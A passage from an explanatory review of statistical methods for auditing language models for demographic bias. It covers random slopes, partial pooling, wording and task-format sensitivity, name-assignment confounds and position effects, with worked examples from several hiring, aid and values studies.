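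If the true average effect is zero but the items have different slopes, the slopes of the items in a particular questionnaire will rarely average exactly zero. With enough participants, even a tiny average becomes statistically significant, so the false alarm rate rises toward 100% as participants are added. Adding items lowers it. In one situation the researchers simulated, the variance of the slopes is less than 1% of the error variance, yet their model implies a false alarm rate of about 36% with 1,000 participants and five items.

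They also gave several questionnaires to 564 people. Older people scored lower on self-actualization. The usual method put the effect at −0.062 with a standard error of 0.015, which is highly significant. With random slopes, the standard error was 0.032 and the p-value 0.066. Much of the effect came from two of the 15 items, both about fear. Age also seemed to reduce curiosity until the researchers included random slopes. One of the five curiosity items, about discussing abstract concepts, had a much stronger relationship with age than the others.

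The curiosity questionnaire had a good Cronbach's alpha (0.80), and in the simulations alpha barely changed as the slopes became more varied, so an auditor can't rely on a high alpha to rule out this problem.

*Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models* attributes another published result to the same omission. Van de Calseyde and Efendić reported in 2022 that when people answer a question twice, averaging their answers improves accuracy more if they give the second answer from the viewpoint of someone they disagree with. Their models had random intercepts but did not let the effect of this instruction vary between questions. The reanalysis concludes that the benefit was probably illusory.

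In a bias audit, the group replaces age, and the résumés or questions replace the items. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five language models 60 Japanese résumés under 12 male and 12 female names. On a scale from 1 to 10, applicants with female names scored 0.162 points higher, with a 95% interval of 0.121 to 0.203. The regression had random intercepts for résumés, language models and pairs of names, but no random slopes.

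The researchers paired names by popularity, so that Haruto goes with Honoka, and the intercept for each pair raises or lowers both names together. It therefore can't account for differences between the two names that are unrelated to gender. If a model favors Honoka for such a reason, that preference counts toward the gender gap. If individual names had effects with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the interval would widen to roughly 0.07 to 0.25. The gap would stop being significant only if the standard deviation were about 0.2 points. The direction of the result may well be right, but the published interval is probably too narrow for a claim about male and female names in general.

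Slopes matter when the auditor wants to generalize. Donnellan and colleagues note that the usual test is correct if a researcher cares only about one set of items. It is also correct for an employer who will use only one set of instructions.

### Partial pooling

An auditor who compares many groups, such as speakers of 40 languages, can treat the groups as random too. The multilevel model then pulls each group's rate toward the overall average, which statisticians call partial pooling:

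pooled rate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × overall average

w = true variance between groups ÷ (true variance between groups + squared standard error)

The weight w is the reliability of the group's rate. Suppose the overall average is 50%, the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and two groups each have an observed rate of 40%. One group has 400 decisions and a standard error of 2.5 points, so w is 0.8 and its pooled rate is 42%. The other has 25 decisions and a standard error of 10 points, so w is 0.2 and its pooled rate is 48%.

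Small groups produce many of the extreme rates in an audit, and pooling moves these rates the most. In the original eight-group run, the estimated true variance was zero after subtracting the noise. Pooling would therefore replace all eight rates, which ranged from 44 to 57%, with their average of 50.5%. Pooling also improves accuracy on the whole. For groups with 25 decisions, it reduces the typical error from 10 points to about 4.5 if the assumptions are correct.

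But pooling can hide serious harm to one small group. Suppose a model's true shortlisting rate for a group is 30%, and the observed rate over 25 decisions is also 30%. The pooled rate is about 45%, so a 20-point disadvantage looks like one of 5 points. The pooled rate's 95% interval, about 37% to 54%, excludes the true rate. The calculation attributes most of the shortfall to chance because it assumes that groups typically differ by about 5 points, which makes a 20-point difference almost impossible. An auditor who publishes pooled rates should also publish the raw rates with their intervals, and collect more decisions for any small group with a low raw rate.

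### A check on an audit of cultural values

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Most questions identified the user's country, through their language or a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models scored each answer from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted from these scores a score for the country's own values, based on the World Values Survey.

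The advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. An ordinary t-test on 840 answers put this difference 15.65 standard errors from zero. But the answers came from only ten dilemmas and ten countries, so Jeripity Venkata checked for clustering with multilevel models on 837 answers. The ICC was 0.27 for dilemmas and 0.19 for countries.

With 84 answers per dilemma, an ICC of 0.27 gives a design effect of about 23, so the 840 answers carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. For Claude alone, the average difference was 0.89 points, which was 10.8 standard errors from zero in the ordinary test and between 3.9 and 6.8 in the multilevel models. The main finding held, but the evidence for it was much weaker than the ordinary test suggested.

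Treating clustered answers as independent makes a significant result easier to get, as the fall from 10.8 to 3.9 shows. The paper claims the opposite and so describes the ordinary test as conservative. Its check was also incomplete, because each model included dilemmas, countries or their combinations, but none included both dilemmas and countries as separate terms. Including both would leave Claude's result about 3 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of around 0.02 with so few dilemmas and countries.

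Random intercepts were enough for this question because the study tested an average, which an unusual dilemma shifts directly. In a comparison of Claude with Gemini, that shift would cancel, and the analysis would need random slopes to show how much the difference between the two models varies from dilemma to dilemma.

Multilevel models deal only with random error. For several survey questions, the paper's reference scores put a country at exactly 1 or 5, which the paper describes as the ends of the survey's answer scale. A national average could reach either end only if every respondent gave the same extreme answer. If the reference scores are wrong, the size of the difference between the advice and the survey is wrong too, and accounting for clustering won't correct it.

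### Few names, few models

A multilevel model can't make five names representative of a population. With so few names, it also can't estimate precisely how much names vary. If the auditor estimates a standard deviation of 11 points between the five names, the 95% interval for it runs from about 7 to 32 points.

With so few names, a simpler method works about as well. The auditor averages the decisions for each name, then uses a t-test to compare one group's five averages with the other's. Averaging first is valid here because each average comes from one independent name, so the sample size is the number of names. With five names per group, 20 decisions per name and an ICC of 0.05, the gap would have to reach about 23 percentage points to be significant.

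Testing only a few language models causes the same difficulty. In the Japanese hiring study, the effect ranged from 0.07 standard deviations for Llama 3.3, which was not significant, to 0.38 for GPT-4o. Hoffstedde and colleagues give an overall 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.26. If the five models are a sample of all language models, an interval based on the differences between them would run from about 0.09 to 0.42. It is usually better to report each model separately and draw no conclusion about language models in general.

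The software may also fail to converge, meaning that it can't find stable estimates for all the terms. This tends to happen when the model has many slopes and few names or wordings to estimate them from. Deleting slopes until the warning goes away brings back the standard errors that are too small. Sometimes the software converges but estimates a variance component as exactly zero. With four wordings, this is weak evidence that wording makes no difference to the gap.

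Bayesian models avoid some of these failures because the prior keeps the estimates within a plausible range. But when there are few groups, the results depend heavily on the prior. In the example with 25 decisions and an observed rate of 40%, the pooled rate was 48% because the true rates had a standard deviation of 5 points. A prior that favored a standard deviation of 2 points would give 49.6%, and one that favored 10 would give 45%. An auditor should try several reasonable priors and report how much the estimates change.

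Researchers can also keep an ordinary regression and calculate cluster-robust standard errors, which use the variation between whole clusters instead of single answers. These require no assumptions about how names or résumés vary, but they are unreliable with few clusters and don't provide variance components. McNeish (2023) argues that no single method suits all clustered data and that researchers should choose one based on their research question.

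Allowing for clusters can also make an interval narrower. Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated their standard errors by clustering the applicants that a model had ranked together. The widths of their main intervals changed by between −87% and +114%, and the intervals shrank where ties left little variation within a set of applicants. None of their conclusions changed.

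## How far do scores move when only the wording or the task changes?

Auditors often build their test items from templates, sentences with blanks for the group and other details. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded seven templates that test whether a sentiment classifier treats men and women differently. Of their 40 rewordings, 13 led to a different conclusion from the original. In 12 of these, the gender difference only gained or lost statistical significance, which can happen by chance, and in one it changed direction. Scores on a fill-in-the-blank test moved much further. With "is" in the template, RoBERTa, an early language model, linked 22% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. The figure was 67% with "was" and 6% with "can be described as". Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail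 Wagging the Dog*, negated the verbs in another test, so that a doctor "did not buy" a bagel instead of buying one. The negation reveals nothing about the doctor's gender, but one model's bias score fell from 41.64 to 13.40, and its rank relative to another model changed.

Later models were sensitive to format too. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2024) tested 12 models on BBQ's gender questions in nine formats, which differed only in the task instruction and in whether the option letters were capitals. On questions with enough information to answer, each model's bias score, on a scale from −100 to 100, varied by 13 to 34 points between formats. Several of these models were right only about a third of the time, as if guessing among the three options. Guessing alone would produce a range of about 9 points, so chance does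 not explain the largest shifts. On questions with missing information, the ranges were 5 to 12 points, compared with about 8 from guessing, so many of those shifts could be noise.

### Five ways to ask the same question

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 200 stereotyped statements about groups defined by religion, age, disability and other attributes. They put every statement into 401 templates, which gave 200 × 401 × 8 = 641,600 responses. One template was a neutral baseline. The other 400 covered 20 conditions, with 20 templates each:

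- five conditions changed the task, for example from a yes-or-no judgment to a choice between two people
- five attributed the statement to someone else, such as the media
- five gave the model a role, such as sociologist or military officer
- five changed the tone, for example to skeptical or indignant.

In a separate test, the researchers kept all of this fixed and asked for agreement in five equivalent ways, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" They tested eight models on 200 statements, and in 274 of the 1,600 model-statement pairs (17.1%), the model changed its answer at least once.

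That figure overstates the effect of wording. A model may change its answer even when the question stays the same, and five questions give it more chances to do so than two or three would. Gan and colleagues therefore sent an identical question three times for 320 of the pairs. The answer changed in 6.3% of them. This is the noise floor, the difference measured when nothing relevant has changed. With three different wordings, the answer changed in 10.5% of the same pairs, averaged over all ten ways of choosing three wordings from five.

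Rewording thus changed about 4 percentage points more answers than repetition did. The 95% interval is 1.0 to 7.5 points if the 320 pairs are independent, but they may not be, because each model supplied 40 of them. When the researchers resampled whole models, the interval widened to −0.5 to 9.0 points. In at least one model, rewording changed fewer answers than repetition did. The data therefore can't establish that rewording would make answers less stable in other models.

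The scores show the effect of wording more clearly. Across the five wordings, the share of statements that a model agreed with varied by 5 points for GPT-OSS 20B, by 14 for Llama 3 70B, and by amounts in between for the other six models. Models gave different answers to identical questions in 4.2% of pairs. Noise at that rate would produce a range of only about 2.4 points, so the changes in wording must have shifted many answers in the same direction.

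The models' ranking changed less than their scores. Under four of the five wordings, at most one of the 28 pairs of models switched order relative to the overall ranking, and under the fifth, four pairs did. If a wording makes every model more agreeable, all the scores rise and the ranking stays the same.

### The same statements in four kinds of task

Changing the task affected the ranking of models more than changing the wording did. Gan and colleagues rewrote the 200 statements in the style of four benchmarks: BBQ, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and CLEAR-Bias. In 9 of the 28 pairs of models, the model with the lower bias score in one task had the higher score in another.

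Some of these pairs were nearly tied, so noise could have reversed their order. But in five of the nine, the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in one task and entirely below zero in another. For example, GPT-5.4 chose the stereotyped answer 6.75 points less often than Llama 3 70B in the BBQ-style task, but 24 points more often in the CrowS-style task.

Faulty rewriting could also reverse a pair. Reviewers checked 200 of the 800 rewritten items and found serious faults in 17. All nine reversals remained after the researchers removed those 17 items, though nobody checked the other 600.

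### One template or many

An auditor limited to 200 responses per model could put all 200 statements into one template or spread the responses over many. To compare these options, Gan and colleagues calculated a reference score for each model from 72,000 responses, covering 360 templates in the 18 conditions that require a definite choice. They then drew 200 responses per model from this set in three ways, 10,000 times each.

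| Source of the 200 responses | Average error | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template, all 200 statements | 10.63 points | 20.6% |
| Random draw from the whole set | 1.86 points | 4.8% |
| Balanced draw from all 18 conditions | 1.75 points | 5.5% |

Spreading the same number of responses across conditions cut the error by more than 80%, and a random draw did about as well as a balanced one. Covering only some of the conditions also helped. With 200 responses, the error was 6.28 points for four conditions and 3.80 for nine. The error in single-template audits varied widely, exceeding 51 points in the worst 2.5%.

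The test's design favors broad sampling because it measures error as distance from the average of all 72,000 responses, and a random sample of those responses tends to land near that average. The conditions also differ in role, tone and task, so the 10.63 points are not the effect of harmless rewording alone. Gan and colleagues weighted every condition equally because they wanted coverage, and they note that these weights don't reflect how people use the models. An average that includes the role of a military officer may be of little use to a company whose model never plays one.

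### Errors that more items do not shrink

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets out which parts of the error shrink as data grow. The researcher first decides whether each source of variation is fixed or random. Wording is fixed if only the chosen wording matters, and random if it stands for a larger set of acceptable wordings. The researcher then estimates a variance component for each random source, as for the generalizability coefficient. In simplified form, with one answer for each combination of item, wording and scorer:

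squared standard error = I ÷ items + W ÷ wordings + S ÷ scorers + IW ÷ (items × wordings) + IS ÷ (items × scorers) + WS ÷ (wordings × scorers) + R ÷ (items × wordings × scorers)

I, W and S are the variances that come from items, wordings and scorers. The double letters are interactions, so IW measures how much the effect of a wording differs from item to item. R is the remaining variance, including randomness in the answers.

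Adding items shrinks every term that contains I, as well as the remainder, R. It does not change W, S or WS, so with one wording and one scorer the standard error cannot fall below √(W + S + WS). Asking the same questions again helps even less, because it shrinks only the part of R that comes from randomness in the answers.

An ordinary confidence interval reflects only the variation between items. As items are added, it narrows around the average for one particular wording and scorer, which may differ from the average over all wordings and scorers. Messing showed this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Three language models judged each match under five wordings of the instructions. With 100 matches, ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording contained the overall average about 95% of the time. With 2,000 matches, they contained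 it only 78% of the time.

Wording sometimes accounts for little of the variation. When Messing had three language models classify 141 responses as safe or unsafe, the models' disagreements about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, while the wording of their instructions accounted for 4%. But a source that adds little variance to single answers may still cause most of the error in their average.

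### Projecting the error of a design

A design projection uses the variance components to predict the standard error of an audit before anyone runs it. Suppose a model's true scores under different wordings have a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a variance of 100. A single yes-or-no answer has a variance of 2,500 squared points when the rate is near 50%. If every answer comes from a different item and the scorer makes no mistakes:

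squared standard error = 100 ÷ wordings + 2,500 ÷ answers

The standard error is √(100 + 12.5) = 10.6 points when all 200 answers come from one wording, and √(5 + 12.5) = 4.2 points when they are split evenly across twenty wordings. The last column of the table shows how often an ordinary 95% interval would contain the average over all acceptable wordings.

| Wordings | Total answers | Standard error | Standard error from the ordinary formula | Coverage of the ordinary interval |
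|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10.6 | 3.5 | 49% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 17% |
| 5 | 200 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 20 | 200 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 90% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 62% |
| 200 | 200 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 95% |

Wording accounts for only about 4% of the variance of a single answer here (100 out of 2,600), but for 89% of the squared standard error when all 200 answers share one wording. Collecting ten times as many answers under that wording barely reduces the standard error. Using a new wording for every answer nearly eliminates the error due to wording.

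The auditor can estimate the variance components from a pilot study that puts the same items into several wordings. The pilot should also repeat some questions exactly, to separate run-to-run noise from the effect of wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates variation due to items, wordings and runs, but treats its wording figure as an upper bound because it may still include run-to-run noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs because of this noise. In one of Messing's tests, a small pilot led to the same broad advice about design as a study 4.5 times as large. Pilot estimates are still rough, and with five wordings the true standard deviation could be almost three times the estimate.

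The same variation lets people choose the result they want. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across wordings, an auditor who tries ten wordings and reports only the highest score will overstate the model's average by about 15 points, and a developer who reports only the lowest will understate it by as much.

### What cancels in a group gap

These projections are for a single score, such as the share of stereotypes a model agrees with. Wording affects a gap between groups less, because a shift that affects all groups equally cancels out. Only the wording-by-group interaction remains, which is how much the gap changes from one wording to another.

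If GW is the variance of this interaction:

squared standard error of gap = GW ÷ wordings + 2 × 2,500 ÷ answers per group

Suppose the gap varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points, so GW is 9. At 200 answers per group, the standard error is 5.8 points with one wording and 5.0 with twenty, so extra wordings make little difference. At 5,000 answers per group, the standard error is 3.2 points with one wording and 1.2 with twenty. The 10.63-point error in BiAxisBias is therefore a poor guide to the error in a group gap, which may be much smaller.

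The shift in scores caused by wording cancels out of the gap between groups only if every group gets the same wordings. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, rebuilt an existing set of decision scenarios from strict templates so that the versions for different races and genders differed only in the demographic terms and the grammar that depends on them. When the wording differs between groups, its effect becomes part of the gap, and collecting more answers to the same wordings won't remove it.

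Gaps vary with wording. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, measured them under 54 combinations of rephrased and reordered instructions. The gaps varied less when models were instructed to reason step by step, but this reasoning also tended to widen the gap when models had to choose between two options.

In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), researchers gave language models moral dilemmas and then revealed a person's demographic group. The models' decisions moved against that person far more often than in the person's favor. When the researchers tried three other wordings on six of the models and 20 of the dilemmas, the effect changed in size but kept the same direction. An auditor could report the direction of such an effect with more confidence than its size.

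### Does GPT describe some groups as more alike?

The way an auditor measures a group difference can also affect whether it appears. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 30-word texts about men and women from four racial or ethnic groups, in 13 formats such as biographies and horror stories. They used a second language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then calculated how similar the lists were. Texts about African Americans were more similar to one another than texts about White Americans were, by 0.33 standard deviations. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. The difference between women and men was only 0.04.

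The published standard error for the racial differences is 0.00065, which is far too small. It was calculated as if the 13 million pairs of texts were independent, but there were only 52,000 texts, and each appears in 499 pairs. The multilevel model also left out random slopes for the 13 formats. Six other ways of calculating similarity gave the same pattern, but all used the same texts.

Lee and Lai (2024), in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4*, suspected that the second model might be the source of the difference. They had GPT-4 give one-word answers instead, such as the sport that a person called Tanisha was playing, and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen answers would differ:

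probability of differentiation = 1 − sum of the squared shares of each answer

If 80% of the answers are "basketball" and 20% are "soccer", the probability that two randomly drawn answers differ is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. An even split gives 0.5. Across 18 situations, no group's answers were consistently more uniform than another's. Answers for men were more uniform than those for women in nine situations and less uniform in eight, with one tie.

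Lee and Lai then replaced "person" with "individual" in the prompts. By their criterion, only 7 of 72 group comparisons gave the same result as before; they had expected about 60. This probably exaggerates the effect of changing one word. They resampled the names 1,000 times to estimate uncertainty, and their intervals for group differences are as wide as they would be if those resamples were 1,000 independent observations per group. For sports, the probability was 0.72 for White Americans and 0.67 for African Americans, a difference smaller than its standard error, yet the published effect size is 1.31, with an interval of 1.22 to 1.41. With intervals that narrow, many comparisons would probably fail to match even if the researchers reran the original prompt. The lack of a consistent direction across the 18 situations is better evidence because it doesn't depend on those intervals.

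The original pattern reappeared when a later study went back to whole texts. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, collected short stories from six models using 200 templates. For GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, stories about White men were the least alike, followed by those about Black men, White women and Black women. The researchers also measured how uncertain each model was about its next word, and found no gender differences in any of the six models and racial differences in only some.

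The pattern in whole stories therefore holds for more than one prompt, but it may depend on the measure. Stories about some groups may really share more plots and phrases, which one-word answers would not show. Or the model that converts texts into numbers may place stories about those groups closer together whatever they contain, which would be a systematic error. Asking people to rate the similarity of the same stories would help distinguish these explanations.

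### Do different wordings measure different things?

A difference in scores between two wordings is measurement error only if both are meant to ask the same question. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) found that models can distinguish between how common a view is, how prominent it is in public discussion, and whether they endorse it. A small change in wording may change which of these the prompt asks about. The study therefore treats its main score only as a prediction of social consensus under one prompt.

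Some of the reversals in BiAxisBias may have a similar explanation. In the CrowS-style task, the model picks the more natural and plausible of two sentences, while other tasks measure something closer to agreement. A model may recognize a stereotype as familiar and still reject it. When Gan and colleagues required both a choice and an explanation, the two did not match in 34.2% of responses. In most of these, the model chose the stereotyped option but did not endorse the stereotype in its explanation.

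In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found that both the size and the direction of group differences varied with the cue used to identify the group. Cues differ in how strongly they suggest the group and in what else they convey, so an average over cues may combine several different effects.

The estimated error can change greatly depending on which wordings are treated as interchangeable. In a test of general knowledge, Messing excluded a wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because the system cut off many of the longer answers that resulted. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised wording's share of the score's error variance to 70%. The exclusion is reasonable because the wording broke a requirement about the answer format. Without such a rule, an auditor could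 drop any wording that gives an unwelcome result.

The attenuation formula offers a partial check on whether two wordings measure the same thing. If they do, models' scores under them should correlate almost perfectly after correcting for noise. If both wordings have a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.8 is as high as noise allows, and the two may be interchangeable. An observed correlation of 0.4 implies a true correlation of 0.5, so the wordings probably measure different things. With eight models, such estimates are imprecise. Still, the five agreement questions in BiAxisBias ranked the models in much the same way, while the CLEAR-style and CrowS-style tasks ordered 8 of the 28 pairs of models differently. Averaging over the agreement questions is therefore easier to justify than averaging over the tasks, whose scores are more informative separately.

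## Can the format of the test create or hide a group difference?

Audits that send language models the same application under different names get conflicting results about who benefits. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits of decisions by language models, most of them about hiring. The models favored women and ethnic minorities in two audits and penalized them in four, and the direction varied in the other two. Several of these audits tested the same model, GPT-3.5. In one of the audits with mixed results, models preferred female names when choosing from a set of candidates but proposed lower salaries for women when considering one candidate at a time.

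The age of the models may explain part of the disagreement. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* asked 14 models for a yes or no on one applicant at a time. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The format was the same throughout, so it can't account for this difference. But only one model was from 2023, so its result may reflect something peculiar to GPT-3.5 rather than its age. Age also doesn't explain why audits of GPT-3.5 itself disagree.

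### The case for comparing candidates

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, argue that comparing two people reveals associations that separate judgments miss. GPT-4 did well on standard tests, correctly answering "not enough info" to 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions. They then had it write short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and suggest who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Across eight models, decisions of this kind followed 19 of 21 stereotypes.

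When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a yes or no about one person at a time, its decisions were less biased. They suggest that this may be because developers train models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. GPT-4 still approved unfavorable assignments for members of marginalized groups about 85% of the time, compared with about 59% for other people.

The workshop question also measures something different from a hiring decision. A model can match Ben with management and Julia with weddings and still rate them equally as candidates for the same job.

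In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and asked them to choose between two résumés, one under a male name and one under a female name, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the female name 56.9% of the time, and each of the 22 chose it more often than the male name. When the models scored the same résumés separately from 1 to 10, those under female names scored only negligibly higher.

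A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large gap. Suppose a model assesses two candidates at 8.1 and 8.2. If it has to answer in whole numbers, it rates both 8, and the gap is zero. If it has to choose between them, it may pick the second candidate every time. The four-fifths rule makes the difference look larger still, because in a choice between two people, selecting one means rejecting the other. Rozado's result gives a ratio of 43.1 ÷ 56.9 = 0.76, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

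Marcuzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in open models when they showed every pair in both orders. In one set of scenarios, where the chosen person gains an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B chose the woman about 88% of the time. When the researchers asked about the man and the woman separately, the gap was close to zero. The difference between the two formats largely disappeared when the text contained enough information to settle the answer.

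Rating each person separately can still reveal a gap between groups, as it did in the Japanese hiring study by Hoffstedde and colleagues.

### Ratings and rankings of requests for aid

Lukk tested whether format could reverse the direction of a group gap. Fourteen models evaluated 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, under White, Black, Hispanic and Asian names. They rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked requests in sets, and divided $10,000 among the requests in a set.

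In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. In the rankings, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 positions below White claimants, with a 95% interval of 0.017 to 0.116. Hispanic claimants ranked 0.044 positions below, which was not significant, and Black claimants showed no clear difference.

Only Asian claimants therefore had significant results in opposite directions, and their advantage in the ratings was barely significant. Lukk's regression also had no term for individual names, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Larger effects did not reverse. Claimants whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more than those who had caused it themselves, and the ratings and rankings also favored them.

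In the money task, the result depended on how obvious the comparison was. Some sets were transparent, with requests that were identical except for the names. In others, which Lukk calls disguised, each name came with a different story. Most models split the money equally in nearly all the transparent sets. The average gap between White claimants and other groups was $36 in the transparent sets and $121 in the disguised sets.

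Part of that increase may be noise, because these are averages of absolute gaps. An equal split has no random error, but different stories make the amounts vary. If they vary by about $500 for reasons unrelated to race, chance alone would produce an average gap of about $60 in the 120 disguised sets each model received.

### A test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They put 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients under the same 40 names Lukk used. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked cases in sets of four. The study used 40,726 requests, including those for follow-up experiments.

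Before collecting any data, the researchers chose their primary test, which was whether the difference between Black and White job applicants reverses between ratings and rankings. They found no sign of a reversal. The difference between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk reported. Comparing Black and White applicants was also a weak test of Lukk's result, because Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. For Asian job applicants, the corresponding interval was −0.29 to 0.24.

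None of the study's 36 planned contrasts, which covered four groups, three fields and three formats, was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Black job applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants' (interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half of Lukk's 0.090. In lending, Black applicants' advantage was 0.045 points (interval 0.016 to 0.074). The lending interval implies a p-value of about 0.002, while the smallest of 36 p-values has to be below 0.0014 to pass on its own. A small advantage in ratings may therefore be real. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 percentage points and not significant.

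Equivalence tests that use Lukk's results as margins provide the best evidence against larger effects. The table shows the same calculation for all three fields.

| Black applicants compared with White | Estimate | Largest difference the data allow | Lukk's effect | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | +0.047 points | 0.084 | 0.090 | Yes, narrowly |
| Lending, rating | +0.045 points | 0.069 | 0.090 | Yes |
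| Triage, rating | +0.003 points | 0.018 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Hiring, ranking | +0.008 positions | 0.052 | 0.067 | Yes |
| Lending, ranking | not significant | at least 0.077 | 0.067 | No |
| Triage, ranking | not significant | at least 0.137 | 0.067 | No |

The first hiring rankings were too imprecise to rule out Lukk's effect, so the researchers collected 12,000 more ranked applications after seeing the result. In lending and triage, the smallest differences they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, both larger than Lukk's effect. The ranking margin comes from Lukk's result for Asian claimants, but the hiring test compares Black and White applicants, so it doesn't rule out a small penalty for Asian applicants even in hiring.

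The audit measured the differences that Vohra and Ravikiran planted in the triage rankings at roughly the right size (0.48 positions for a planted 0.50, for example), although it could not reliably detect the smallest ones. But planting differences in finished rankings can't show whether the ranking task itself was sensitive to a slight preference. Each disguised set contained applications of four different levels of quality, and a slight preference for a name can reverse the order of two nearly equal résumés but not of a strong one and a weak one. Lukk's stories were meant to be roughly interchangeable, which may have made those rankings more sensitive.

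When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's materials on their five models, the results had the same direction as before, but neither was significant (−0.064 positions for Asian claimants and +0.193 points for Black claimants). They suggest that the reversal may depend on something in those materials, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish this.

### How different résumés looked like an effect of wording

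In a further experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the rating instructions for hiring. Under the first new wording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with White names 3.43, an apparent gap of −0.32 standard deviations. Under the original wording, applications with Black names had scored slightly higher.

The cause was how the names had been assigned to applications. Suppose an auditor assigns 40 names in rotation to 12 applications. Both numbers are divisible by 4, so the first application only gets names 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. If those names are all White, that application never appears under a Black name. A similar pattern gave the Black names weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones given to White names.

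When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the new wording fell from −0.32 to −0.01 (interval −0.07 to 0.06). They also found almost no effect after reassigning the names so that each application had an equal number from every group. An auditor can catch this error by checking whether each group's applications had the same average score before the change.

### How the order of candidates affects the result

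Language models often favor a candidate because of the candidate's place in the list. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the first-listed candidate gained 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference was 0.049 standard deviations, but the data are not enough to establish that position had the larger effect.

The effect can be much stronger when a model chooses between two people. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found that GPT-4o-mini picked the candidate in the favored position in 92.8% of pairs containing a man and a woman. The three models they tested, all now old, tended to favor the first of two strong candidates and the second of two weak ones.

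A model that favors the first position can show a group gap if one group is listed first more often. Suppose a model picks the first of two equal candidates 60% of the time, and the auditor lists the White candidate first in 70% of pairs. The White candidate then wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% of the time and the other candidate wins 46%, an 8-point gap even though the model prefers neither group. Showing every pair in both orders removes this gap.

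Even when an audit tests both orders, a strong position effect can hide a preference. Yin and colleagues give an example in which a model scores option A at 5.0 and option B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, the first option always wins, so A and B each win half the time and the model appears to have no preference. At a higher temperature, random variation sometimes outweighs the position effect. With the amount of variation in the example, B wins 62.5% of the time across both orders. So if a model nearly always picks the first candidate, an even split is not evidence of equal treatment.

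### What happens when the model must choose

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, examined forced choices in 41,717 résumé comparisons by nine open models. The résumés had no names, but a section on community activities and interests suggested that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. When the models had to choose between an Anglo candidate and one from another group, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39. If the rates come from the same pairs, that corresponds to about 28% against 72%. When the instructions allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared.

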